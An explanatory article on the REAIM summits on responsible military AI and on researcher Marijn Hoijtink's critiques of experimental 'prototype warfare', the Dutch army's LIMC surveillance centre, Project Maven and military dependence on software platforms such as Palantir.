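# Marijn Hoijtink on the REAIM summits on responsible military AI

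## The REAIM summits and the Dutch role in them

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023. The second was in Seoul in September 2024, and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit ended with a non-binding document that governments could endorse. In these documents, "responsible AI" roughly means developing and using AI within the law and according to stated principles, such as testing systems and keeping humans accountable for decisions.

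Marijn Hoijtink is a research professor in international relations at the University of Antwerp and works on military technology and the changing character of war. According to the university's *Research team* page, Hoijtink leads Platform Wars, a project on how technology companies and their digital platforms shape military practice. The Utrecht research group IRW reported that Hoijtink spoke on a panel about the impact of military AI at the first REAIM summit and moderated another on its regulation.

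### Why the Netherlands convened the first summit

Before 2023, governments discussing military AI focused mostly on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. These talks began in 2014 in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. By 2022 they had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, but not on a ban or even a definition of an autonomous weapon.

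Some of the pressure for a Dutch initiative came from parliament. Courthouse News traced the summit to a 2021 letter in which the Dutch parliament asked ministries to look into whether AI needed a legal framework. The cabinet's July 2021 reply to a policy note by the member of parliament Belhaj may be part of the same exchange.

Two official advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, then published a joint report on autonomous weapons, updating their 2015 advice. Its subtitle translates as "the importance of regulating and investing". The councils argued that the Netherlands needed partly autonomous weapons of its own and that governments should ban fully autonomous ones. They also saw the speed of innovation and industry's leading role in it as reasons for further regulation.

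The cabinet answered on 17 June 2022 with a letter from the foreign and defence ministers, the *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022). The ministers sorted the states in the Geneva talks into four camps, from those content with existing law to those seeking a wide new ban. The Netherlands, they wrote, had long belonged to a camp that wanted existing law clarified but would not yet commit to a ban. They now accepted the advice to work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But they declined to pursue it outside the CCW, the route governments had taken to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Many CCW members, including the major military powers, had little interest in such a move, and the ministers doubted that a treaty without those powers would be effective.

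In this letter, the ministers mentioned the summit in their reply to the sixth recommendation, which concerned the joint development and production of partly autonomous systems with allies, along with export controls and investment screening. As part of that recommendation, the councils had also called for regular consultation between governments, companies and research institutes. The ministers replied that military use of AI had to rise on the global agenda, that the Netherlands would organise an international conference for this purpose, and that the initiative would cover more than autonomous weapons. The placement is unexpected and may be an accident of drafting, but it fits the ministers' outlook, since they also wrote that the armed forces had to apply new technologies to keep a "technological edge".

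The wider scope was practical because armies also use AI in logistics, intelligence work and decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions to human commanders. Talks about autonomous weapons leave much of this aside. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Dutch wanted to move beyond autonomous weapons, include participants other than states, and give the search for norms new momentum. A summit also gives no government a veto, since those that dislike the final document can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from doing so.

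The term "responsible AI" came into defence policy from the United States, not the Netherlands. The United States adopted ethical principles for military AI in February 2020, and NATO agreed its own in 2021. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, written a month after the meeting in The Hague, credits the summit with bringing the idea to a wider community of states, but notes that Western governments and their partners still largely drove it.

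Wopke Hoekstra, then foreign minister, made the public case for acting early in *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit* (2023). He argued that earlier agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had come only after irreversible events, whereas AI had "not been unleashed on the battlefield", so governments still had time. He compared the moment to the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, which laid the groundwork for an international system based on law. His premise was already doubtful, since Courthouse News reported that same week that Ukrainian forces were using a mobile application that draws on satellite imagery and other information to help them fire at Russian targets.

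South Korea co-hosted the first summit, which gave the series a sponsor outside Europe and NATO. It announced there that it would host the second. The Dutch and South Korean governments have worked together since then, including at the United Nations.

### Who took part, and how

Companies, academics and civil society groups take part in REAIM alongside governments. The Dutch prepared for this over several months. They presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly in 2022, then consulted states region by region and talked with industry. They also gathered fifty experts in a former naval storehouse in Amsterdam to collect input, according to the Dutch government's *Expert workshop on responsible use of AI in military systems*. The speakers included the head of responsible AI at the US Defense Department's digital and AI office.

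The summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023 and had two tracks. The open track had about 25 panels organised by different institutions, and more than 300 people attended Hoijtink's. Registration was free. HCSS, a Dutch think tank that took part, advertised plenary sessions, debates, workshops, an academic forum, a student track, and many industry pitches and demonstrations. The other track was a closed meeting of 80 states, many represented by ministers, on the second day.

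The Dutch government's *About REAIM 2023* lists three themes. The first, "Mythbusting AI", covered the technical characteristics people need to understand to apply AI responsibly. The second, deployment and use, covered what military applications mean in practice and their benefits and vulnerabilities. Under the third, "governance frameworks", participants were to discuss which rules already exist and what could strengthen them.

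The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russian diplomats have since called the process "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

Openness was also limited at the summits themselves. Companies and academics could speak, exhibit and lobby, but government representatives agreed the final text. The 2026 document describes REAIM as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative".

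### What the Call to Action contains

The first summit resulted in the Call to Action. The text REAIM issued has 25 points. The first sixteen are observations and general undertakings, and the other nine are under the heading "Our call to action".

The endorsers first write that AI offers "great opportunities", that it can improve decision-making, and that some applications could reduce the risk of harm to civilians. They also list concerns about unreliable systems, unclear liability, the human role and unintended escalation, and concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" the consequences of bringing AI into military work.

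Point 8 is an attempt to reconcile the two sides. Adopting AI too slowly may leave a country at a military disadvantage, while adopting it too soon, without enough research and testing, may cause inadvertent harm. Any defence ministry could agree with both claims without changing how fast it planned to buy AI.

The endorsers stress that military use of AI must fully accord with international legal obligations, and they apply this to how armed forces collect, share and delete data. They also "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions", which is a promise of effort and leaves open whether those humans are commanders, ministers or engineers. They ask for human oversight too, but "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". One can read this as a reason to design systems that leave people time to think, or as permission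 for less oversight wherever the machine works faster than its operator.

The requests to states are mild. The endorsers invite governments to draw up national frameworks, strategies and principles, train people, and share what they learn. They call on companies to "support and promote" responsible use. They also encourage companies to share good practices, subject to national security and to "restrictions on commercial proprietary information", so a supplier can keep its methods secret for commercial reasons and still comply with the request.

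The text does not contain the word "weapon" or mention humanitarian law, targeting or procurement. The endorsers do not define responsible AI, rule out any use, set a deadline or appoint anyone to check on progress. Jessica Dorsey, a Utrecht law professor who works with Hoijtink on a project about algorithmic warfare, told Courthouse News that the pledge "lacks any kind of enforcement mechanisms" and obscured the way toward a binding instrument. Their collaboration does not show that Hoijtink shares this criticism.

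The United States used the summit to present its own Political Declaration on military AI, which was more specific than the summit's text but also non-binding. Its twelve guidelines included legal reviews and oversight by senior officials of high-consequence applications such as weapons. Neither document refers to the other, and by mid-2026 the United States had suspended its work on the declaration.

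At the close of the summit, the Dutch government also announced the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The commission was to work out how to define military AI and how governments could oversee it. Its experts reported in September 2025.

### What Seoul and A Coruña added

The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) issued in Seoul, has 20 points and is more concrete. The endorsers name international humanitarian law and single out applications that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat and AI in cyber operations. They call it "especially crucial" to keep human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Their statement that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" is firmer than the promise made in The Hague.

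The commitments are weaker than the subject headings suggest. The endorsers commit to "further discussions" about developing measures for rigorous testing, national oversight and accountability frameworks. They encourage legal review procedures but do not require them. They also say that efforts on responsible AI should "not hamper" research, experimentation and innovation.

In A Coruña the aim was to move from principles to practice. The Pathways to Action, from REAIM (2026), has 28 points, many of which describe things a ministry could actually do:

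- assess the legal, humanitarian and operational risks of a system before deploying it, and update the assessment as conditions change
- write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement, and tie each system to the uses for which testers have validated it
- keep audit trails, with a mechanism for reporting incidents
- appoint a national focal point, for example a chief responsible AI officer

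The endorsers also state that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. Like GC REAIM, they want AI to be "responsible by design", with the principles built in from the earliest planning stage. The procurement point matters most for suppliers, since a buyer can turn a testing requirement into a condition of sale. No earlier REAIM document mentions procurement. The four points on engagement with industry and academia set no conditions for suppliers. The endorsers use them to call for joint initiatives with companies and academics, including basic research on making AI secure and reliable, and for raising awareness of the three documents among national industries. They also invite companies to tackle design problems in user interfaces, and ask future hosts to strengthen links with industry so that the two sides can turn the principles into practical guidance.

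The Pathways to Action has no equivalent of the Seoul sentence on nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, found only two of GC REAIM's five core recommendations in the document. The three that governments left out included a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The commentary attributes this omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on their arsenals.

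### Attendance and endorsements

| Summit | Dates | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | 15–16 February 2023 | 80 | 57 to 60 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul | 9–10 September 2024 | more than 90 | 61 | endorsed | did not endorse |
| A Coruña | 4–5 February 2026 | 85 | 40, later 45 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

Sources differ on the figures for 2023. Courthouse News reported on the closing day that 60 countries had endorsed and 20 others had attended without signing, but these numbers look rounded. Just Security's count of 57 endorsing countries, published a month later, is probably more accurate. The Dutch government put total attendance at around 2,000, and IRW put it at some 2,500. India, Brazil, South Africa and Austria were among the countries that did not endorse.

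Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) reports that 61 countries endorsed the Seoul document and roughly 30 governments attended the summit without endorsing. China was now among those that did not endorse. Israel, which was already using AI-enabled systems in Gaza, had endorsed neither REAIM document.

RSIS counted 40 endorsements of the Pathways to Action by 26 February 2026. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*, an undated and presumably later list, has 45. It adds Austria, but India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel are still absent. Even on the higher count, only a little over half of the attending states have endorsed the document, compared with about seven in ten in The Hague.

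When RSIS published its count, nobody had offered to host a fourth summit. Kenya did so in June 2026, and the summit is due to take place in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to Host 2027 Global Summit on Military AI*. The Dutch and the Koreans have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted their joint resolution on military AI for the third year running in 2026, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The United States voted against the 2025 resolution and stayed away from the resulting talks in Geneva in June 2026. The older negotiations on autonomous weapons, whose slowness helped prompt the Dutch initiative, continue. In November 2026 the delegates agreed to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition had softened the wording, and Arab News'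 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the result as no firm commitment.

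## What Hoijtink said at The Hague about experiment and accountability

Hoijtink's session, "Realities of Algorithmic Warfare: Use, Impact and Regulation", came straight after the opening of the summit on 15 February 2023. The fullest account is from Intimacies of Remote Warfare (IRW), whose project on algorithmic warfare co-hosted the session. The audience included politicians, academics, campaigners and defence ministry staff.

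The first panel was about use. Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark described autonomous functions that armed forces already use, and Frans Osinga, a commodore and professor of war studies, spoke about why they want more. Hoijtink's panel, the second, was about impact. The third was about regulation. Jessica Dorsey, who moderated it, said that people still know too little about how AI systems weigh information, and Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher based in Denmark, said that the law had made little progress.

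IRW's summary paraphrases Hoijtink without quoting her. Utrecht University's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare* lists her as a member of the co-hosting project, so her colleagues wrote the summary. HCSS, whose research director Tim Sweijs also took part, confirms the theme and the panellists but reports none of her remarks. It places the session two hours and twelve minutes into the day's recording. Hoijtink gave an interview to the Dutch broadcaster BNR afterwards.

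According to IRW, Hoijtink told the audience that an "experimental way of warfare" raises pressing questions about transparency, accountability and democratic control. IRW's summary then makes several points without naming a speaker. It states that humans are losing their place in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, and raises the question of who is responsible when the wrong person dies. It also states that AI has often made mistakes in hiring and ethnic profiling, and that war is likely to make such mistakes worse.

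These points are probably Hoijtink's too, because she has made similar ones elsewhere. In *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (2023), Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues point to bias and error in police algorithms and argue that war amplifies the problem. According to IRW, Hoijtink later said in a BNR programme on Gaza and Ukraine that people delegate responsibility for civilian harm to the technology.

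### The disagreement with Osinga

Osinga wanted to take some of the hype out of military AI, but he also said that "the train has left the station" and pointed to what armed forces and companies were already investing in it. According to IRW, Hoijtink disagreed with him and argued that AI and related technologies are the reason the approach to warfare is changing. The summary doesn't specify which of Osinga's claims she was rejecting.

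Sweijs made a longer sceptical case on Hoijtink's own panel. In the remarks, published in *The Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*, Sweijs (2023) argued that real changes in war tend to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", because an army has to rework its concepts and organisation around a new tool before it makes much difference. Strategists had announced an era of air war soon after the Wright brothers' first flight, and later an era of cyber war. But Sweijs also said that armies were already using AI to speed up decisions and find targets, and that its effects would grow.

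The two sides are closer than they appear in IRW's summary. In her published work, Hoijtink calls the military's expectations of AI "speculative" and argues that they have already changed how armies buy, test and use technology. This argument does not depend on AI working well, so Osinga could accept it and still doubt the promises. They still disagree about whether a new military outlook amounts to a new kind of warfare when much of the fighting, as in the trenches of Ukraine, looks old.

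### Why failure does not count against an experiment

Robert Leonhard, a US lieutenant colonel, coined the term "prototype warfare" in 1998. He expected technology to change too fast for mass production, and thought armies would do better to field small numbers of prototypes, each suited to a particular mission. *'Prototype warfare'* (Hoijtink, 2022) traces how Western armed forces later took up the idea. They worried that China and Russia were catching up, and that ordinary procurement was too slow to absorb new technology.

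The Pentagon opened an innovation office that could award prototype contracts without following many of the usual acquisition rules. The British Army asked its soldiers to take calculated risks with "a higher than normal tolerance for failure". The Dutch army set up "field labs" with start-ups and universities, often without formal permission.

Armies have always experimented, but Hoijtink considers it new that they do so constantly, almost as an end in itself, and in live operations. She quotes a British general who expected deployed operations to become "the ultimate laboratories for innovation".

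Hoijtink draws on the anthropologist Michelle Murphy, who studied development projects in 1970s Bangladesh. In a controlled trial, a bad result counts against the thing being tested, but Murphy found a looser kind of experiment, in which failure only meant that someone should design a better one. Hoijtink applies this to war. The army expands a prototype that works, and when one fails, it still gains data and a reason to invest in the next version. Critics who show that a system does not work therefore achieve little, and those who object on legal or ethical grounds are told that it is "merely" an experiment. The people who live where the army tries out its systems suffer the consequences of the failures.

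Hoijtink added two concerns in a short essay for Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues' *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025). One is that experiment blurs the line between development and use, since armies field risky or contested systems partly to improve them. The other is that it blurs the line between war and peace. If technology improves through trial and error in combat, an army that wants to stay ahead always needs somewhere to fight, and war becomes "endless and everywhere".

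The evidence for the first concern is good, because armed forces describe the practice themselves. The second concern goes further than the evidence. Hoijtink shows that armies use wars as chances to test, but not that any government has started or prolonged a war for that purpose. Ukraine, her main example in 2025, is fighting because Russia invaded it. As she notes, Ukraine's digital minister wanted to make the country "the world's tech R&D lab", which complicates the claim that armies push the risk onto others, although Ukrainian soldiers and civilians near the front had less say than the minister.

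Hoijtink's sources are mostly strategy papers, speeches and trade-show talks, in which armed forces and companies have reason to sound bold. She quotes *Deploying Prototype Warfare*, by the British defence company QinetiQ, on using experimental tools "at an earlier stage of readiness in live environments". The same text goes on to say that the challenge is to do this safely. That may be only a sales line, but it shows that not all advocates of prototype warfare treat failure as harmless.

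### Rules that assume testing comes first

Rules on military technology usually assume an order: engineers build a system, testers and lawyers check it, and then the army fields it. REAIM's calls for testing mostly follow this order. Hoijtink's argument, applied to them, suggests three ways in which it can break down:

- If soldiers on operations are part of the test, there is no finished product to approve beforehand.
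- If engineers change the software after each operation, the approval covers a version that is no longer in use.
- If the army calls a deployment an experiment, it can dispute whether the rules for deployed systems apply at all.

IRW does not report that Hoijtink made this point about REAIM's documents at the summit, and the Call to Action did not yet exist when she spoke.

Testing in advance has limits even when everyone follows the rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, Bode and Bhila (2024) distinguish bias that predates the system, bias from its technical design, and "emergent" bias, which appears once people use it. Testing before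 deployment can catch only some emergent bias.

This is a reason to repeat the checks, not to drop the first one. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out such an approach, building accountability into a system's design, its integration into targeting and its legal reviews. The 2026 Pathways to Action is also a step in this direction, since it includes a request that states update their risk assessments as conditions change. This approach would meet Hoijtink's objection only if armies counted their field experiments as deployments.

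### The Land Information Manoeuvre Centre

Hoijtink's most detailed case is the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), a data centre that the Dutch army founded at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Gould and colleagues reconstructed its history from 1,600 pages of emails, minutes and orders, which the government released after a request from the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*.

In late 2019 the army's intelligence branch set up a unit to practise collecting and analysing information from the live internet, including social media. Government lawyers objected. The army has broad powers to do this during operations abroad. At home it needs a formal request from another state body and an exemption from the privacy rules on personal data, and it had neither.

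The pandemic gave the unit a way to proceed. On 19 March 2020, a week after the government announced the first lockdown, the commander of the armed forces authorised LIMC. By the following Monday, its members were working under the new name in the same barracks. Their commander told them to prepare for "experiments".

LIMC first predicted which hospitals would need more respirators and masks. It then began tracking the mood and behaviour of Dutch citizens, including people in anti-vaccination groups and the Black Lives Matter movement. Military lawyers had told it not to process personal data, so it used Meltwater, a commercial marketing tool that rates the sentiment of online posts, believing this kept it within the rules. HCSS, which later took part in Hoijtink's session, offered the army the use of its data laboratory. LIMC sent alerts about planned demonstrations and weekly reports on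 disinformation to the police, the justice ministry and the national counterterrorism coordinator, though none of them had made a valid formal request.

The lawyers called the legal basis "razor thin at best", and senior officers asked them to be more constructive. The counterterrorism coordinator submitted a request, but LIMC started work before the defence ministry had approved it, and in mid-2020 the ministry's policy department declined to approve it. In August, officials told LIMC to stop sending its reports to outside bodies. The army kept planning, and in October its commander set aside resources for a permanent centre.

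*NRC Handelsblad* exposed the centre on 16 November 2020, and the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, halted its work. She told parliament that LIMC had been an "experimental environment". In February 2021 the ministry's own lawyers concluded that the centre had acted outside the law. An independent commission agreed in December 2022, but suggested making the law more flexible to deal with threats that fall between war and peace.

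The case supports much of what Hoijtink argues. The army acted first and looked for permission afterwards, and the minister used the word "experiment" as a defence. Hoijtink writes that Bijleveld also admitted the army had used the pandemic partly because it could not practise these methods in combat at the time. In its advice, the commission treated the failure as a reason to change the law.

But the defence did not work, and officials, journalists and members of parliament stopped LIMC within eight months. The people it watched were Dutch citizens, protected by privacy law and a national press. People under surveillance by the Dutch army in Mali or Iraq would have had much less protection. LIMC's main fault was that it had no legal mandate, so the centre would have been unlawful even if its software had passed every test in the REAIM documents.

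### Civilian harm and the case for field testing

Gould, Hoijtink and Linde Arentze, a doctoral researcher, have since shifted their research from surveillance to killing. "Tracing Algorithmic Harm: From Innovation to Deployment and Impact on Civilians" examines the full life cycle of military AI, according to the podcast Intelligence Explosion's *The Algorithmic Kill Chain*. In a related magazine article, summarised in Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones*, they start with civilian harm in Gaza and elsewhere and trace it back to the officers who used the systems and the companies involved. A rule that only requires a human to approve the strike covers one part of that process.

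The three had argued in 2024 that even this link was weak in Gaza. According to IRW's summary of their article, AI made targeting faster, human oversight shrank and civilian harm grew. It is hard to say how much of the harm came from the software, because Israeli commanders also decided how many targets to attack and how many civilian deaths to accept, and they could have made the same decisions with slower tools.

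CNA, a US research organisation, is more hopeful. Its researchers analysed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, identified twelve ways such harm comes about, and concluded that AI could help reduce all twelve. Perry World House describes a gap between such claims about what armed forces could do with AI and what happens in practice.

Supporters of prototypes argue that early use exposes faults while they are still cheap to fix. War on the Rocks' *The Path to Prototype Warfare* draws on the scholar Stephen Rosen, who described how armed forces can build a prototype, test it in exercises and only then decide whether to mass-produce it. *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar case for the Royal Navy, which has too few ships for its tasks and needs equipment that can change faster than an enemy's countermeasures.

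Simulation is a poor substitute. At a symposium in Utrecht before the summit, where Hoijtink also spoke, the founder of a Dutch military AI start-up said that the firm trained its algorithms only in simulated settings because very little data reflects the complexity of real war zones. Intimacies of Remote Warfare reports that speakers referred to this remark several times. An army that relies on simulation may discover its algorithms' worst faults during its first serious battle.

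This is a strong argument for field exercises. It is much weaker for systems that help choose whom to attack in a real war, because the person who discovers a fault may be the one it harms. It also depends on armies recording their mistakes. At Hoijtink's session in The Hague, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, showed a film about how little data Western forces collect on the people they hit. Without that data, an army cannot tell a successful strike from a failed one and has little to learn from.

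### Project Maven and the strike on Minab

Project Maven is the best test of both positions, because it has gone from pilot to large-scale use in war. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 to detect objects in drone footage, and within eight months it was supporting missions against Islamic State. Google, an early contractor, withdrew after thousands of its employees protested. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, described Maven as the beginning of "prototype warfare", and Hoijtink built the 2022 article around that phrase.

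Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Project Maven, described its early trials in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The team went to Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". At first, the markers on the screen flickered, the software picked out far too many objects, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The team then sent a specialist to work beside them and adjust the system. Eventually the software spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, and sceptics began to change their minds.

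Both sides can cite this story as evidence. Use in the field revealed faults, and the team fixed some of them. But the choice of Somalia is close to what Hoijtink means when she writes that armies leave the risks to people "over there".

Maven's next major trial was in Ukraine. Manson said it still was not good enough, but its supporters could argue inside the US government that it was very helpful. This fits Hoijtink's claim that a disappointing result leads to further investment. The investment may still have been reasonable, since the system was improving. To judge whether the Pentagon was sensibly persistent or indifferent to failure, one would need to know what result would have led it to stop.

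By April 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven's main software platform, and it supported the war against Iran that began on 28 February. US forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, though Manson cautions that AI may not be the reason. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were taking over at three of the six points in the decision process where people had been involved, and at a fourth the human was becoming a supervisor. Commanders still made the final decision to strike and remained responsible for it.

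One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven platform, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Hoijtink is not known to have commented on the strike, so any link to her argument is inferred from her earlier work.

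Minab is weak evidence about experiment, because Maven was nine years old by then and no longer a prototype, and outdated intelligence can lead to a wrong strike with or without AI. At most, it shows that years of use in the field did not prevent the error. If outdated intelligence was the cause, better object recognition would not necessarily have helped, and a faster process may have left people less time to notice the mistake.

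The strike is more directly relevant to the question of who is accountable for the deaths. Manson says that systems like Maven could make this easier to establish, because they tag every piece of data and investigators could trace a decision through the records. But the armed forces hold those records. By 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

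## Industry at the summits and military dependence on software companies

Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, spoke at the first REAIM summit in 2023. Palantir is a US company whose software combines data from many sources for armies, police forces and intelligence services. In *Platforms on the Frontline*, published in February 2025, Hoijtink and van der Kist questioned whether states could hold such companies to the REAIM framework. The Netherlands is a good test case because its government convened the summit but also uses Palantir's software, which it now wants to stop using.

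### The companies' case

Karp appeared on stage with John Thornhill, the innovation editor of the Financial Times. According to AI Business' *Palantir CEO*, he argued that Russia was at a "massive disadvantage" in Ukraine because it lacked AI, and he called targeting without algorithms "clearly a failure". Karp had already said that Palantir was responsible for targeting technology in Ukrainian tanks and artillery. That claim contradicted Hoekstra's premise at the same summit that AI had not yet reached the battlefield.

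Russia's poor first year in Ukraine had other causes, such as bad planning and supply, so it is weak evidence of what targeting software can do. Karp also had a commercial interest. Palantir reported its first profitable quarter that week, and governments provided $1.07 billion of its $1.91 billion revenue in 2022. But he also said military AI had to be explainable, and asked who would be responsible if an AI system made the decision. IRW's summary of Hoijtink's session includes much the same question.

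The French defence company Thales made a fuller case in *Responsibly deploying and mythbusting AI* (2023), an interview with two of its researchers about the summit. Michel Varkevisser and Gregor Pavlin complained that the press kept presenting military AI as the Terminator. Pavlin, who spoke on a panel about decision-support systems, argued that this draws attention away from software that can affect critical decisions "with potentially detrimental effects". Hoijtink could agree, since much of her work is about such systems.

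The researchers propose building safeguards in from the start. The customer, users, lawyers, ethics officers and developers should first agree on what problem a system is meant to solve and in what setting. Once it is in use, someone should keep monitoring it and reassess its performance if necessary. Thales also wants systems to show users the data behind a conclusion and to explain their results. The company had already delivered AI for planning missions, classifying objects and detecting cyber threats, so its engineers had practical knowledge that most diplomats lacked.

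This argument is reasonable because it is hard to add an explanation or an audit trail to a finished system, and the people who trained a model are often best placed to know where it will fail. It also fits the summit's three themes, under which the organisers wanted companies to share technical knowledge and suggest ways to contribute to governance.

But the method Thales describes requires a customer who can insist on it. A company has good reason to accept a ministry's demands while the ministry can still buy from another supplier, but Hoijtink's argument is about what happens when the ministry has no other supplier.

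### How a platform makes an army dependent

Jasper van der Kist works with Hoijtink on the Platform Wars project in Antwerp. Their essay for Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, is about software platforms. A software platform gathers an army's data and lets the army or other firms build their own applications on it.

Armies collect more and more data from sensors in their equipment and store it in separate databases. Technology companies offer to combine and analyse this data, as the US company Anduril does with its platform Lattice. They then open their platforms to outside developers, and Anduril publishes a software kit that developers can use to write applications for Lattice. More applications make a platform more useful to armies, and more users make it more attractive to developers, a pattern known as a network effect.

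The companies also work hard to get their platforms adopted. Palantir sends engineers to the US Defense Department to train staff and adapt the software to their needs. Anduril builds military hardware, or buys firms that do, and uses it as a "Trojan horse" for its software. Such companies have plenty of venture capital, so they can also buy smaller competitors and connect the acquired products to their own platforms. Hoijtink and van der Kist expect this to lead to lock-in, where an army stays with a supplier because it has become too costly to move its data, rebuild its applications and retrain its people.

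Much of this is a forecast, which Hoijtink and van der Kist base on the history of companies such as Facebook, Uber and Amazon. They concede that the newcomers may not end the dominance of the traditional arms makers. The comparison has limits, because a defence ministry, unlike a Facebook user, is a large customer that can negotiate its own contract, and it belongs to a government that can change the law. Dependence on suppliers is also not new, since an air force that buys a fighter jet may rely on the manufacturer for decades. A data platform may still make an army more dependent than a jet does, because so many of the army's other systems run through it.

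The essay also gives a reason to doubt that companies will voluntarily disclose the limits of their products. In April 2023, two months after Karp's call for explainable AI, Palantir released a video in which a fictional officer monitoring Eastern Europe runs operations with the help of a chatbot. The company promised ethical use, but the video left out known problems with language models, such as their unpredictability and people's tendency to trust automated advice too much. The video was an advertisement, and Palantir may have told its customers more.

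Only one sentence in the essay is about REAIM, and it is Hoijtink's most direct known comment on the initiative. Hoijtink and van der Kist write that these dependencies "raise questions about states' ability to control these companies" and to align them with frameworks such as REAIM, "if they are to survive the next Trump Administration at all".

This is a doubt rather than a finding. It comes without any discussion of the summit documents or any named company that refused to follow them, so the reader has to fill in the reasoning. States would have to pass REAIM's principles on to their suppliers, mainly through contracts. If a ministry cannot credibly threaten to switch suppliers, it has little leverage when it asks for an audit trail or an explanation of how a model ranks targets.

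The remark about Trump has proved half right, since the summits have survived but the United States did not endorse the 2026 document. This matters for the argument about companies because Palantir and Anduril are American, and the US government has more power over them than any other government does.

### The earlier study of Google's free toolkit

Hoijtink was studying platforms before the first summit. In 2022 she and A. Planqué-van Hardeveld published a study of TensorFlow, Google's free, open-source toolkit for machine learning. A version of it is a chapter in van Hardeveld's *Google's expansion into security* (2025). They read TensorFlow's guide, glossary, blog and tutorials, watched recordings of its conferences, and followed an online introduction to AI. They compared this material with military policy papers, speeches and press reports. They chose a commercial product partly because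 armies keep most of their own platforms secret.

Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld studied the software platforms on which developers build and run their models, whereas other scholars of algorithmic warfare had concentrated on the algorithms. A toolkit like TensorFlow consists of ready-made parts that people can combine without fully understanding how they work. This lets many more people experiment, including soldiers and civilian staff far from any central laboratory.

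They also drew on media scholar Anne Helmond's research on how social media companies spread across the web. Facebook let other websites use its functions, and their data then flowed back to Facebook in a form it could use. Facebook therefore controlled the data even though the work was spread across other sites. Application programming interfaces, which connect programs, were important because their owner decides who gets which data and on what conditions.

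Van Hardeveld's chapter describes TensorFlow as a model that the US military tried to copy in its own platforms. The chapter also shows that outside programmers who improve an open-source toolkit may be helping to build military technology. Google said that its work on Project Maven was "for non-offensive uses only", but protesting employees objected that the military could easily use the technology to assist in attacks. TensorFlow remained free for anyone to use after Google withdrew. Hoijtink and Planqué-van Hardeveld acknowledge that the details of TensorFlow's role in Maven are still unclear.

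The study is good evidence that companies influence armies through software as well as lobbying, but weaker evidence for the later argument about lock-in. A ministry can copy open-source code and keep running it after the company has left, whereas Palantir supplies its software under a contract.

Hoijtink discussed Gaza and Ukraine in the BNR interview, part of the "Big Five" series. According to a summary by RAW, the Utrecht project on algorithmic warfare to which she belongs, she described the rise of a "military-industrial-commercial complex" in which Google, Microsoft and Palantir play an important role. She also said that AI speeds up fighting, reduces human control over life-and-death decisions, and increases the scale of destruction. These effects are a separate concern from dependence on a supplier, because an army could cause them with software it built itself.

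### The Dutch plan to replace Palantir

The Dutch armed forces have used Palantir's software on a small scale since 2010, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster NOS. On 2 June 2026 Jagtenberg, an MP for D66, the prime minister's party, asked about a press report that the company could access secret defence data. The exchange led Derk Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, to promise parliament an explanation of his policy, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's internal note *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support Systems’*.

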